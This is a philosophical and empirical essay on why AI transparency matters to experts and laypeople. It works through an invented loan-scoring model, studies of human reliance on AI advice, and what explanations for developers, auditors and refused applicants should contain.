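# The value of AI transparency for experts and laypeople, and what explanations for each should contain

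## Transparency, explanation and two kinds of value

Banks, hospitals, courts and employers use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help decide who gets a loan, which patient needs treatment first, who gets parole and who gets an interview. AI transparency is the availability of information about a system, its use and its outputs in a form the audience can understand. An explanation is narrower and tells someone why the system gave an output or behaves as it does. Most people who write about AI favour both, but *Is explainable artificial intelligence intrinsically valuable?* (Colaner, 2022) points out that they agree much less about why.

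One view is that transparency matters to experts and laypeople for different reasons. Experts want it because it helps them find and correct a system's errors. For laypeople, living under decisions they cannot understand is a wrong or a loss in itself, even when the decisions are correct. If that is true, an explanation that helps an engineer find a fault may do nothing for a person who wants to know why a bank turned her down.

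### How a system becomes opaque

A system is opaque when nobody, or at least not the person concerned, can say why it gave an output. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018), a law-review article that much of the later debate draws on, distinguishes several causes. A firm may hide that it scores people at all. It may disclose the scoring but withhold the method, as a trade secret or to stop people from gaming it. Or it may publish source code that only a programmer can read. These causes are not unique to AI, since firms kept their methods secret long before they had machine learning.

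On their account, two properties that people tend to conflate do set machine learning apart. A model is inscrutable when its rules are so numerous and entangled that nobody can work through them, even with full access. It is nonintuitive when nobody can see why a rule should hold, even though the rule itself is clear. They illustrate nonintuitiveness with an example from the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who imagined marketers choosing which shoes to advertise to someone based on the fruit that person eats for breakfast.

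An inscrutable AI system is opaque even to its own makers. Walmsley (2020), in *Artificial intelligence and the value of transparency*, explains inscrutability by contrast with older AI, in which a programmer wrote the rules and the computer applied them. The public might not follow such a program, but somebody could always read the code and work out the output. In machine learning, people supply the data and the computer produces the rules, which are mappings from inputs to outputs that fit patterns in the data and change as more data arrives. Often nobody had noticed those patterns before, which is much of the method's appeal, but it also means that the rules have no author who could explain them. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) describes models whose internal state consists of millions of interdependent values, and large language models now have billions. A developer can print out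 all of these values and be no closer to explaining why the system gave a particular answer.

When exactly does a model pass out of reach? Selbst and Barocas borrow a test from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton: can a person simulate the model, that is, work out which output follows from which inputs? Four mathematical properties make this easier:

- linearity, where the output changes at a steady rate as an input changes;
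- monotonicity, where raising an input always pushes the output in the same direction;
- continuity, where a small change in an input never produces a sudden jump;
- low dimensionality, meaning few variables (people cannot picture a graph with more than three).

As a model loses these properties, simulation gets harder and at some point fails. The test is modest, as they say, because someone who can predict a model's every output may still have no idea why its rules are what they are.

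### What an explanation adds to disclosure

Some writers use "transparency" to mean disclosure alone. *Black box medicine and transparency* (Ordish, Brigden and Hall, 2020), a report for the PHG Foundation, a British health charity, follows the philosopher Onora O'Neill in this. It warns that an organisation can satisfy a demand for transparency by publishing a mass of material that nobody outside it can use. The definition given at the start is stricter, since an audience learns nothing from information it cannot understand. The worry is still a good one, and it explains why the PHG report turns from transparency to explanation, which is an act of communication and can succeed or fail.

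An explanation has two parts, the thing to be explained (philosophers call it the explanandum) and whatever explains it (the explanans). Ordish and colleagues use the example of the space shuttle Challenger. The failure of the O-ring seals explains the explosion, while an astronaut's previous occupation does not, though both are facts. Anyone giving an explanation therefore has to select among facts, and selecting well requires knowing what the person is asking and why. Explanations also have to stop somewhere. A child can answer every "because" with another "why", but the first answer may still have been a good explanation. An explanation is not defective merely because it is incomplete, which is important when the full account runs to billions of numbers.

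The same information can also yield different explanations for different people. In *A Multistakeholder Approach Towards Evaluating AI Transparency Mechanisms*, Lucic, Srikumar and colleagues (2021) give the example of one set of calculations about which inputs mattered to a model. An ordinary user might get a ranked list of the most important inputs, while an engineer might get a separate plot for every input with a value for every case. The paper also extends explanations beyond the model's behaviour to the process behind it: what its makers built it for, where the data came from, how they tested it and who is responsible for monitoring it.

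### An invented loan decision

A worked case makes the main types of explanation easier to see. It is invented, and so are all its numbers. A lender predicts whether applicants will default, using this formula:

log-odds of default = −3.0 + 0.04 × (debt as % of income − 30) + 0.6 × (missed payments) − 0.1 × (years of credit history − 5)

Log-odds express a probability in a form that lets influences on it be added together. The log-odds of default, *L*, are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of default to the probability of repayment. The probability of default is then *p* = 1 / (1 + e^−L). The lender refuses a loan if this probability exceeds 10%, which corresponds to log-odds of about −2.2.

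The applicant has debts equal to 45% of her income, two missed payments and one year of credit history. Her log-odds of default are −3.0 + 0.6 + 1.2 + 0.4 = −0.8, which is a probability of 31%, and the lender refuses her.

This model is about as easy to simulate as a model can be. It has three inputs, each of which pushes the log-odds steadily in one direction, and anyone with a calculator can run it. The only jump comes at the 10% line, where the lender turns a probability into a yes or a no. If the applicant finds the decision opaque, it is because the lender hasn't explained it or because she is unfamiliar with log-odds. Any difficulty in explaining this decision will be worse with a model that really is inscrutable.

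A feature attribution measures how much each input raised or lowered the output relative to a reference point. A convenient reference point here is an applicant with debts at 30% of income, no missed payments and five years of history. For this applicant, the bracketed terms and the missed-payments term are all zero, so the log-odds are −3.0 and the probability is 4.7%.

| Input | Reference applicant | This applicant | Contribution to log-odds |
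|---|---|---|---|
| Debt as % of income | 30 | 45 | +0.6 |
| Missed payments | 0 | 2 | +1.2 |
| Years of credit history | 5 | 1 | +0.4 |

The contributions add up to 2.2, exactly the distance from −3.0 to −0.8, but the changes in probability do not add up in the same way. Making each of the three changes to the reference applicant separately raises the probability by about 4, 9 and 2 points, roughly 15 in all, while making them together raises it by 26. The contributions also depend on the reference. If the reference applicant's debts were also at 45%, this applicant's debts would contribute nothing. The attribution can be read directly from a formula this simple, but for complex models engineers need special methods that estimate it after the fact. Lucic and colleagues name two, SHAP and LIME.

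A counterfactual explanation states which changes to the inputs would have changed the output. If the applicant had missed no payments, her log-odds would have been −2.0 and her probability of default 11.9%, so the lender would still have refused her. If her debts had also been 35% of her income, the probability would have been 8.3%, and the lender would have approved the loan.

Comparing the two explanations shows that the attribution alone can mislead an applicant. It ranks missed payments first, with more than half of the total, so an applicant who hears only this will naturally but wrongly conclude that she would have got the loan without them. The attribution is accurate, but it doesn't show whether removing the missed payments would have changed the decision.

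Counterfactual explanations also leave room for choice. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, whose proposal Selbst and Barocas describe, want the explanation to give the smallest change that would have produced a different answer. They picture each applicant as a point in a space with one dimension per input, and look for the shortest distance from that point to the region of approval. But many different changes would get this applicant approved. Clearing the missed payments and cutting debts to 40% would be just enough (9.98%). Cutting debts to 10% and changing nothing else would also work, as would having fifteen years of credit history instead of one. Which change is smallest depends on how many percentage points of debt count as much as one missed payment, and the lender's formula doesn't settle that. Selbst and Barocas find no formal guidance in the law on which measure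 of distance to use, so somebody has to choose one.

### Instrumental, intrinsic and constitutive value

If we ask why a lender should explain its decision to a loan applicant, one answer is that she could then spot a mistake in her record. If we ask why that matters, one answer is that it could help her get a loan she is able to repay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) uses a similar chain of questions to introduce intrinsic value. Each answer names something that is good because it leads to the next, and the chain has to end at something that is good in itself.

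Instrumental value is the value something has as a means to something else, such as fewer errors. Another means to the same end can replace it. If the lender could remove every mistake by auditing its records, an explanation meant only to catch mistakes would no longer be useful.

Something has intrinsic value if it is valuable for its own sake, even when it brings no further benefit. The philosopher G. E. Moore proposed testing for this by imagining the thing existing in complete isolation and asking whether it would still be good. To apply the test loosely to the loan, suppose that the lender's records are correct and its formula is sound, that the applicant will never apply for credit again, and that no regulator or journalist will ever look at the case. Anyone who thinks something is still lost if she gets no reason believes that the explanation has intrinsic value.

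They may not have shown that it is good for its own sake, though, because it could instead have constitutive value, which is the value something has as part of a good. Giving someone reasons may be part of treating her with respect, as listening is part of a conversation, rather than a means of bringing that respect about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that a thing may get value from a whole it belongs to without being a means to that whole. Much of the value that writers on AI call intrinsic looks constitutive, since they usually explain it by pointing to dignity, autonomy or respect. The difference matters because, if reasons are valuable as part of respect, a grudging or incomprehensible reason may have no value at all.

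The word "intrinsic" has two meanings. Korsgaard (1996), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, first published in 1983, separates whether a thing has its value in itself or from some other source from whether people value it as an end, for its own sake, or as a means. Korsgaard's example is a beautifully enamelled frying pan, which may be good for its own sake because of the part it plays in someone's life, and so because of its relations to other things. The traditional view, as *A Distinction in Value* (1999) reports it, treats the two distinctions as one. Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, adds the case of a man who values his wedding ring for the sake of his marriage, and so neither for its own sake nor for its effects. Writers on AI mostly use "intrinsic" to mean "for its own sake". Colaner, for instance, contrasts it with value as a means to fairness, trust or accountability.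 This usage is probably wise, since an explanation's value to a refused applicant surely depends on her relation to the lender, and so is hardly a value the explanation has in itself.

### Experts, laypeople and a simple pairing

An expert is someone with the knowledge and the role to oversee a system: a developer, an auditor, or a professional who uses its outputs. A layperson is someone without specialist knowledge of the system or of the field in which it is used. A decision subject is the person that the system's output, or a decision based on it, is about. Decision subjects are often laypeople, but some have specialist knowledge, such as a data scientist applying for a loan.

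Expert and layperson are roles, and one person can hold both at once. A doctor who uses a diagnostic model is an expert in medicine and often a layperson about the model, while the engineer who built it may be the reverse. Either kind of knowledge can be the relevant one, so "give the experts more technical detail" is a poor rule unless it specifies which experts.

Crossing the two roles with the two main kinds of value gives four cells, and none of them is empty.

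| | Instrumental value | Intrinsic value |
|---|---|---|
| **Expert** | A developer finds that a model tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and retrains it. | A radiologist wants to understand how a model reads a scan, though the answer will change no patient's treatment. |
| **Layperson** | A refused applicant learns which debts to pay down before she applies again. | A refused applicant who will never apply again still wants to know why. |

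The claim that experts value transparency instrumentally and laypeople value it intrinsically covers only one diagonal of this table. It fails as a strict rule because some experts value transparency intrinsically and some laypeople value it instrumentally. *Challenges for Transparency* (Weller, 2017), which is also the source of the wolves and huskies example, lists eight purposes that transparency can serve. All eight are instrumental, and several concern ordinary users, who may want to predict what a system will do or to challenge a decision about parole or credit. Not all of the purposes serve the person who receives the explanation. A company may explain a recommendation to get a click, which is why Weller distinguishes an explanation's audience from its beneficiary.

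A weaker version of the pairing might be defensible. Intrinsic reasons might carry more weight for laypeople, or they might be the reasons that remain once experts have dealt with the errors. It is also unclear whether the pairing describes what people want or what someone owes them. People can want things that nobody owes them, and a lender can owe an applicant an explanation only because she needs it to protect herself, which would make its value instrumental.

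### How the distinction entered the debate

The unease is older than machine learning. In a 1992 work on bureaucracy, David Luban, Alan Strudler and David Wasserman treated the moral intelligibility of people's lives as a central part of the common good. Daniel Solove, writing about databases in 2001, took Franz Kafka's *The Trial* as his model. He argued that it was dehumanising for people to have no meaningful part in decisions about them.

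Selbst and Barocas gathered this material and considered it alongside the more practical arguments. They found three beliefs about why anyone should open the black box.

**Explanation as an inherent good.** Respect for autonomy, dignity and personhood calls for explanation even if nothing further comes of it. They accept that this value is real but set it aside, saying they lack the space and expertise to do it justice. They also argue that it is hard to measure or compare with other values, that it does not automatically outweigh accuracy or fairness when explanation conflicts with them, and that it offers little guidance on what sort of explanation to give. The last problem is the most serious for anyone designing an explanation on this basis.

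**Explanation as a means to action.** An explanation can tell people how they might get a different result. American credit law already requires lenders to send notices for roughly this purpose, and counterfactual explanations serve it best. Selbst and Barocas think the aim is worthwhile but limited. Such explanations teach people the rules behind a decision without showing whether those rules are good, and they shift the burden of a bad outcome from the system's designers to the people who receive it.

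When people can see the grounds for a decision, they can argue about whether those grounds are acceptable. The standard example is a model studied by Rich Caruana and colleagues, which predicted complications from pneumonia and linked asthma with a lower risk of death. The pattern in the data was real, because patients with asthma watched their breathing, came to hospital sooner and were treated more quickly. A hospital that relied on the model's output might have given them less care. Someone with a little medical knowledge could recognize the problem, but only if they could see the rule the model had learned.

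The article is mostly about evaluation and leaves out government decisions, where due process raises separate questions. Technical research has also focused on evaluation. Zerilli observes in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that most work on explainable AI treats explanation as a way for interested parties to assess whether a decision is justified. Weller had already warned against the opposite mistake of treating transparency as a goal in itself. For example, if safety tests show that a self-driving car hardly ever crashes, it may make sense to put it on the road without fully understanding how it works. Colaner then took up the question Selbst and Barocas had set aside, arguing that explanations also have intrinsic value because unexplainable systems can be dehumanising.

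*Critical Engagement*, an article on AI in healthcare, reports that writers who ask why transparency matters in medicine typically answer that doctors or hospitals owe it to the patient, as a condition of informed consent, legitimacy or accountability. The article itself focuses on the practitioner, who has to assess why a model recommends what it does and decide how far those reasons should change her own judgement.

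## Specifying an explanation for experts who oversee a system

On the instrumental view, an explanation is valuable to an expert who oversees an AI system only if it helps her do her job. It may help her find errors, decide when to follow or overrule the system, establish who is responsible for a bad decision, and fix whatever caused it. Brand, an AI ethics researcher at Télécom Paris, similarly argues that explanations allow people to justify what they did, which makes it possible to hold them responsible, and that responsibility is part of what it means for humans to stay in control.

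If explanations are only a means to better decisions, a more accurate model could replace them, and several philosophers have concluded that an overseer needs only accuracy.

### The case that accuracy is enough

The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known version of the argument in 2019, about medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have prescribed lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century although nobody is certain why it works. Patients mostly want a treatment to work, and diseases would go undiagnosed if people chose a model because they could follow it. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) rejects the argument but quotes its conclusion that, without concrete assurance of some offsetting benefit, a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice".

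*Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) recounts how another philosopher, Krishnan, suggested alternatives to explanations in 2020 for each purpose they are supposed to serve. According to Krishnan, a good track record can also justify relying on an output, and anyone can check for discrimination by comparing outcomes between groups, without looking inside the model. Krishnan also held that a person who wants to combine her own judgement with the system's only needs to know which features the system considered.

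Durán and Jongsma's "computational reliabilism", from 2021, is more demanding. They say a doctor is justified in believing that a recommended chemotherapy dose is right if a reliable process produced it. But a high test score isn't enough to make a process reliable. People also have to specify, code, use and maintain the system in line with what experts know about the field. A system that rated criminality from photographs of faces might do well on a test but would still fail this standard, because experts have no reason to think that face shape indicates criminality. An auditor who applied the standard would need a lot of information about the system, though none of it would explain a particular output.

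All of these arguments judge a procedure by its results. Buijsman compares them to John Rawls's account of a criminal trial, which is a just procedure if it convicts the guilty and frees the innocent often enough. The arguments are strongest where explainability reduces accuracy, but the studies Buijsman cites don't find a consistent trade-off between the two. London's argument gives a lender no reason to choose an opaque model over a simple one that predicts equally well.

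### From an accurate system to an accurate decision

Buijsman is willing to judge by results, but he thinks his opponents look at the wrong ones. In high-risk settings a person usually makes the final decision, so the result that matters is how well that person decides with the system's advice. This makes aspirin a weaker precedent than it seems. Doctors knew that aspirin worked because patients who took it felt better, whereas a test of a diagnostic model usually compares its outputs with a set of stored cases. Hatherley and colleagues cite a warning that we cannot infer better patient outcomes from better diagnostic accuracy. Matching the evidence for aspirin would require a trial of doctors using the model.

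Overseers want appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Buijsman's main examples of how hard this is include *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023), a study in which about 200 crowd workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. For each review, they gave an answer, saw the AI system's advice and could then change their answer, earning 12 cents for each correct decision. Those who got advice without explanations were right 55.5% of the time before they saw it and 53.9% afterwards. Buijsman concludes that the system, though 86% accurate, made no difference, because people kept their own answers 72% of the time when they disagreed with it.

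That reading is mistaken, because the advice people saw was right only half the time. The model was 86% accurate in general, but Schemmer and colleagues deliberately chose equal numbers of reviews that it got right and wrong. The advice could hardly have helped people, who were already right slightly more often than it was. Anyone who switched to the model's answer at random could expect to become slightly less accurate.

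They do seem to have switched more or less at random. They kept a right first answer against wrong advice 72% of the time, and a wrong first answer against right advice 70% of the time. If they had switched at the same rates on a representative set of reviews, where the advice really was 86% accurate, and if their mistakes were independent of the model's, their accuracy would have risen from 55.5% to about 65%. So the system would have helped, but with its help they would still have been about 21 points less accurate than the system alone. Buijsman's conclusion still holds in this form, but it is open to the awkward reply that perhaps the lender or the hospital should take the person out of the decision.

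Dell'Acqua's evidence from professionals is stronger. In 2022 he had 181 professional recruiters evaluate 44 job candidates with the help of an AI system. Recruiters with an 85% accurate system did worse overall than recruiters with a 75% accurate one. They also spent less time and clicked less, which suggests they had stopped paying attention. More experienced recruiters tended to think for themselves, which helped them with the less accurate system and hurt them with the more accurate one.

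A study of 758 management consultants found something similar with GPT-4. Consultants who used the model did 40% better than those who didn't on product innovation, where it was strong, but 23% worse on business problems, where it lacked context. A short training session made the loss bigger (29%, against 16% without training). Buijsman suspects that the consultants copied the output with too little thought.

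Telling people how accurate a system is doesn't solve the problem either. He also reports a 2019 crowd-work experiment by Yin and colleagues, in which people agreed with a model 81% of the time when told it was 95% accurate and 75% when told it was 60% accurate. Feedback on the model's actual performance changed their agreement more, but still by much less than the performance itself had changed.

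### Whether explanations help people overrule a system

London could accept all of this and still deny that explanations solve the problem. On average, they have done little to improve decisions. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) reports a meta-analysis that found no significant difference in how well people decided with and without explanations. Buijsman lists further experiments in which feature attributions or counterfactuals helped little or not at all, including a 2023 study of clinicians' prescribing by Nagendran and colleagues. *Critical Engagement* discusses another 2023 study of clinicians, by Jabbour and colleagues, who found no improvement in diagnosis and attributed this partly to the clinicians' limited knowledge of AI.

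More technical knowledge may not be enough, though. *When is Explainable AI Useful?* (Robbins, 2025) describes an experiment in which people with advanced training in mathematics and machine learning classified cases. Those given SHAP attributions found them confusing and did no better than those without them.

Some explanations make people more likely to follow wrong recommendations. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), people followed wrong recommendations 70.9% of the time when the explanation consisted of predicted outcomes, compared with 62.5% with feature-based explanations and 62.0% with no explanation.

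In a more recent experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations in ordinary language made people more inclined to follow the system, with no measurable difference between right and wrong advice. Appropriate reliance rose by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but people overruled wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference well within chance. When a system is usually right, following it more often will improve an overseer's score without making her better at catching errors, which is her job.

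Language models show a related pattern. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large preregistered experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when sources were cited or when they could see inconsistencies in a bad explanation. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the underlying evidence tended to report relying less on the system, while those who used its explanations tended to report relying on it more. These are correlations, and sceptical people may be more likely to look for evidence in the first place.

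Buijsman argues in reply to these disappointing results that if an explanation doesn't improve understanding, its failure is little evidence of what understanding would achieve. In several of the experiments, people with explanations were no better at predicting what the system would do with new inputs. This argument could be used to excuse any failure, but it can at least be tested. Researchers can look for explanations that do help people predict a system's outputs, then see whether those people make better decisions.

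The most instructive success so far comes from experiments with mazes. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the ease of accepting it. Across five studies, 731 crowd workers had to identify which of four exits a maze led to, helped by a simulated AI system that was right 80% of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path to the system's proposed exit, and it ran through a wall when the system was wrong.

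In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, it reduced this overreliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected it to work in the medium mazes too. Solving a big maze by hand is slow, but checking a highlighted path for walls is quick. Explanations that were easier to read reduced overreliance further, as did higher pay for correct answers. On this account, many earlier explanations failed because checking them was as much work as doing the task, as when reading an AI system's commentary on a passage takes as much effort as reading the passage itself. Buijsman also cites a 2025 study by de Jong and colleagues, in which partial explanations reduced overreliance.

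An explanation can make an output easier to check only if the output can be checked. Mazes are a favourable case because anyone can see an error in the path, whereas a loan officer has no such visible error to look for. Robbins distinguishes outputs that someone can verify, such as a diagnosis of skin cancer that a biopsy will confirm or refute, from outputs that nobody can verify, such as the claim that someone is the best candidate for a job.

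He also doubts that anyone can tell whether an after-the-fact explanation is accurate, and compares it to judging a translation without knowing the original language. That seems too pessimistic, because an engineer can alter an input that the explanation describes as decisive and see whether the output changes.

It also matters who took part. Schemmer's, Vasconcelos's and Yin's participants were crowd workers, while the recruiters, the consultants and the clinicians in the two medical studies were professionals. The maze studies are the best evidence that explanations can help overseers, but none of their participants oversaw anything for a living, and the results from clinicians are discouraging. Comparisons between experiments are also rough, because researchers measure appropriate reliance in several ways and, according to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), have done little to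 establish which are valid.

### What a developer, an auditor and a professional user need

The experiments suggest that an explanation for an overseer should include whatever lets her check or correct something with less work than she would otherwise need. What to include therefore depends on her role. Hatherley and colleagues point out that an explanation written for people with a background in computer science may be useful to a system's makers and auditors but tell a doctor almost nothing.

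| Role | What she has to decide | What the explanation should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | What to fix, and how | Training data and its gaps; failed cases with their inputs and intermediate steps; internal mechanisms, where methods exist to find them |
| Auditor | Whether the system may stay in use, and on what conditions | Purpose and thresholds; origin of the data; error rates by group; known failures and repairs; how often staff overrule the system, and with what results |
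| Professional user | Whether to follow this output | Evidence she can check; uncertainty in this case; known failures in similar cases; relevant facts the system did not have |

A developer can sometimes diagnose a failure from outputs alone, as when Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the highway. Most failures are subtler. Buijsman mentions techniques, pioneered at the AI company Anthropic, that isolate the parts of a neural network responsible for a certain behaviour. Developers can then alter those parts directly, sometimes with unintended effects. A description of internal mechanisms is therefore useful to a developer for experiments, but not yet as a complete account of the system.

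Multi-agent systems take extra work to oversee. Several language models ("agents") each do part of a task and pass messages to the others, so an error can start in one agent and surface in another. For *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people at one large technology company who had built such systems, eight of them in technical roles. One wanted to see what information an agent had each time it made a decision, because corruption could enter at that point. Another wanted a log of what information the agents fetched, which tools they picked and why, and how they interacted. For people outside the development team, the builders suggested model cards (short documents that describe a model's training data, suitable uses and known biases) and a plain list of what the product can't do.

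One builder said that developers usually start to think about transparency when something goes wrong. That is a good reason to keep logs from the start, because nobody can examine a message the system never stored. The "catch-22" of the title is that customers need transparency before they can build a system into their business, but they first want proof that it works, so nobody prioritizes transparency early on. The study records what 13 people at one firm said they wanted, and doesn't test whether getting it would improve their oversight. Still, almost everything they asked for was a means to something else, such as debugging, auditing or winning users' trust, which fits the view that experts value transparency instrumentally.

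Krishnan is right that comparing outcomes will show an auditor a difference between groups. But the comparison won't show what to do about it, because that depends on whether the difference comes from bad data, the model or the way staff use the model. The auditor also has to find out who is responsible. Buijsman describes how responsibility can be lost when the person who made a decision says she followed the system and nobody can explain why the system erred. The auditor's file should therefore name the people who approved the system for this use and set its thresholds. It should also show whether the person who made the decision had the time and information to disagree with the system.

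Professional users want different things from the same tool. Hatherley and colleagues cite interviews in which some medical practitioners wanted an AI system to be as accurate as possible, while others wanted it only to point out suspicious regions of an image that a pathologist would examine anyway. A highlighted region may be enough for someone who will look for herself. It helps little if a doctor has already looked and disagrees, because it shows where the model found its evidence but not why that evidence is good.

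Statements about uncertainty and known failures need to be specific. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* reports evidence that warnings change people's awareness more readily than their behavior. A doctor can easily ignore a general notice that the system can make mistakes, but a note that it often misses a certain condition in patients like the one being treated at least tells the doctor what to look for.

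### The loan as an auditor's file

An auditor given only the invented lender's formula could not judge whether the lender should keep using it. She would want to know who set the refusal line at a 10% probability of default, and why. She would also ask which past loans the lender used to estimate the weights, what happens when a credit record contains a mistake, and how often loan officers overrule the formula. Most importantly, she would want to compare the formula's predictions with actual outcomes for each group of applicants. Here is what she might find for two groups, again with invented numbers.

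| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Approved | 700 | 500 |
| Defaults among the approved | 35 (5%) | 25 (5%) |
| Refused | 300 | 500 |
| Average predicted probability of default among the refused | 25% | 25% |
| Actual default rate among the refused | unknown | unknown |

The lender can make the mistake of lending to someone who defaults or of refusing someone who would have repaid. The file shows how often it made the first mistake, and the rate is the same in both groups. It can't show how often the lender made the second, because refused applicants had no loan to repay. The numbers in the file would be the same whether the refused applicants in group B would have defaulted 25% of the time, as the formula predicts, or only 12% of the time. If the true rate is 12%, the formula overstates their risk by about a factor of two, and the lender has probably turned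 away many people whose risk was below its own 10% cutoff.

However, an auditor should not count every refused applicant who would have repaid as an error by the model. The refused applicant from the worked case had a 31% chance of default, and so a 69% chance of repaying. Even if every prediction is perfect, most of the people this lender refuses would have repaid. They are refused because the lender chose to refuse anyone whose predicted chance of default is above 10%. To assess the model, the auditor asks only whether the refused applicants would have defaulted as often as it predicted.

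Her prediction is also based on little evidence. Two missed payments add 1.2 to the log-odds, so an applicant with two can fall below the cutoff only if low debts or a long history offset them. Debts at 30% of income and nine years of history are just enough. If the lender has always used this rule, it has never lent to anyone with two missed payments, debts at 45% of income and one year of history. The 31% figure comes from assuming that patterns among safer borrowers also hold among riskier ones. The feature attribution is accurate but doesn't show this, so the auditor's file should state how many past borrowers resembled each kind of applicant.

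The lender could find out more by approving a random sample of the people it would normally refuse, but the sample would have to be fairly large. With 50 such loans in group B, the lender should expect about 12 defaults if the formula is right and 6 if it overstates the risk by a factor of two, and chance could easily hide that difference. With 200 loans the figures are 50 and 24, which is a clear enough difference, but the lender has then paid for dozens of defaults and some borrowers have taken on debts they couldn't manage. The lender could instead look at refused applicants who borrowed elsewhere, but it wouldn't know how they differ from those who found no lender. The file should give the error rate among refused applicants as a range and describe the method used to estimate it.

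### Doctors who learn from a model

So far the expert has been a check on the system, but *Critical Engagement* examines what the system can do for the expert. In its first example, a doctor favours one treatment and a transparent model recommends another, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. She investigates and finds a genetic disposition that she had overlooked. With an opaque model, the patient might have received the same treatment, but the doctor would have learned nothing she could apply to the next patient. If the transparent model had picked up a false association with ethnicity, she could have caught that too.

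In one real case from the article, an AI system linked levels of creatinine, a substance that doctors measure in blood, with the outcomes of cardiac arrest patients on a certain form of life support. Researchers then included creatinine in a new score for deciding which patients should receive that life support.

One objection is that a model's reasons may make no sense to a doctor. In an example the article takes from its critics, a model recommends palliative care over chemotherapy for a patient called Hal, largely because he plays badminton. The article replies that badminton may be a sign of an active life, and that the doctor could use it to start a conversation about what Hal values. But this reply would justify almost any feature, since an imaginative doctor could find a meaning in it. The article also warns elsewhere that doctors may unknowingly invent justifications for a model's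 decisions. The creatinine case is more convincing because researchers went on to test the idea.

The article says this value is still instrumental, because doctors gain skill and knowledge and patients benefit. It also behaves like instrumental value, in that the costs may outweigh the benefits. The article accepts this for emergency medicine, where studying a model's reasons takes time that the patient may not have.

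Another of its examples is harder to fit into the simple pairing of experts with instrumental value. A doctor favours one treatment, and an opaque model with a better record than any human doctor recommends another. She can keep to her own judgement, knowing that this is probably worse for the patient, or defer without knowing what was wrong with her own conclusion. According to the article, she may sacrifice her integrity if she defers. Suppose the model is right and she will never see a similar case again. If deferring still involves a loss, the loss isn't in the outcome, and understanding the recommendation would have constitutive value for her, as part of acting on her own judgement.

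The dilemma may be less severe than it sounds. Doctors routinely defer to specialists and laboratories without reconstructing their reasoning. A doctor with good evidence that the model is more accurate than she is should probably become less sure of her own conclusion, and then following the model wouldn't go against her convictions. She still can't tell the patient why this treatment is better, except that the model is usually right, and many doctors would feel that as a failure in their work even if the patient recovered. So experts do have reasons that go beyond outcomes, but those reasons are weak compared with the patient's health, and it would be hard to defend a doctor who gave a worse treatment to preserve her integrity.

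### Giving an opaque system a different role

Buijsman thinks hospitals and lenders can use AI without accepting bad oversight, even if accuracy isn't enough and explanations of opaque systems mostly disappoint. In his view, the final decision has to be explainable. An organisation can therefore use a system that nobody understands, as long as the system doesn't produce the decision itself, or something close to it, for a person to approve. He concedes that if an opaque system improves results despite every difficulty with oversight, the argument from outcomes gives no reason to reject it, though he also thinks the people affected have their own claim to an explanation.

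He gives three examples. In the first, an AI system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, suggests hypotheses and the tests that would most reduce the uncertainty, rather than predicting whether the patient has sepsis. The doctor then makes a diagnosis that she can explain entirely from the test results. In the second, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, one radiologist and one AI system read each scan independently, instead of the usual two radiologists. If either flagged a scan, the woman had further tests. This approach found more cancers with less work. In the third, a health insurer lets an AI system pay claims that score above a threshold, and employees evaluate the rest without AI assistance. Anyone whose claim is rejected can then get reasons from the person who rejected it.

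Of the examples, the sepsis system comes closest to meeting Buijsman's standard, provided that doctors stay skilled enough to notice when it has failed to suggest a test. In the screening trial, a woman whom only the AI system flagged has to return for tests, and nobody can tell her what it detected. Buijsman answers, correctly, that the eventual diagnosis doesn't depend on the system, but the recall is itself a decision that burdens her. The insurer's employees know that a claim reached them because something about it was unusual, which may make them more suspicious of it.

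The lender could copy the insurer by letting an opaque model approve loans on its own and sending every other application to a loan officer, who would decide without seeing the score. The refused applicant would then get her reasons from the officer who refused her. The auditor would also benefit, because officers would approve some people whom the model alone would have refused, and the lender would begin to learn whether such people repay. Those approved would be the most promising of the group, so their record would overstate how often the rest would repay. The auditor would also need to check whose applications go to the officers. If the model passed on far more applications from group B than from group A, people in group B would wait longer for their loans, and nobody at the lender could tell them why.

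## Judging whether laypeople are owed transparency for its own sake

An overseer does not, in principle, need explanations if something else makes her decisions just as good. But a refused applicant may be owed an explanation even when the decision is right and nobody can do anything about it. We can test this by imagining a case where an explanation would be of no use to the applicant and asking whether there is still a reason to give it.

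### Holding the outcomes fixed

The test compares two versions of a case that differ only in whether somebody explains the decision. The decision is equally correct in both, and everyone's life goes on in the same way afterwards. If the version without the explanation is no worse in any respect, the explanation was valuable only for its effects.

Most real cases don't help us judge whether laypeople are owed transparency for its own sake, because a real explanation nearly always has some use. We can return instead to the refused loan applicant from Moore's test, whose records are correct, who never plans to borrow again, and whose case no regulator or journalist is looking at. We can also suppose that she wanted the loan to buy the flat she rents, that the owner has now sold it to someone else, and that nobody has the power to reopen the decision. What the lender tells her won't change how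 it treats other applicants.

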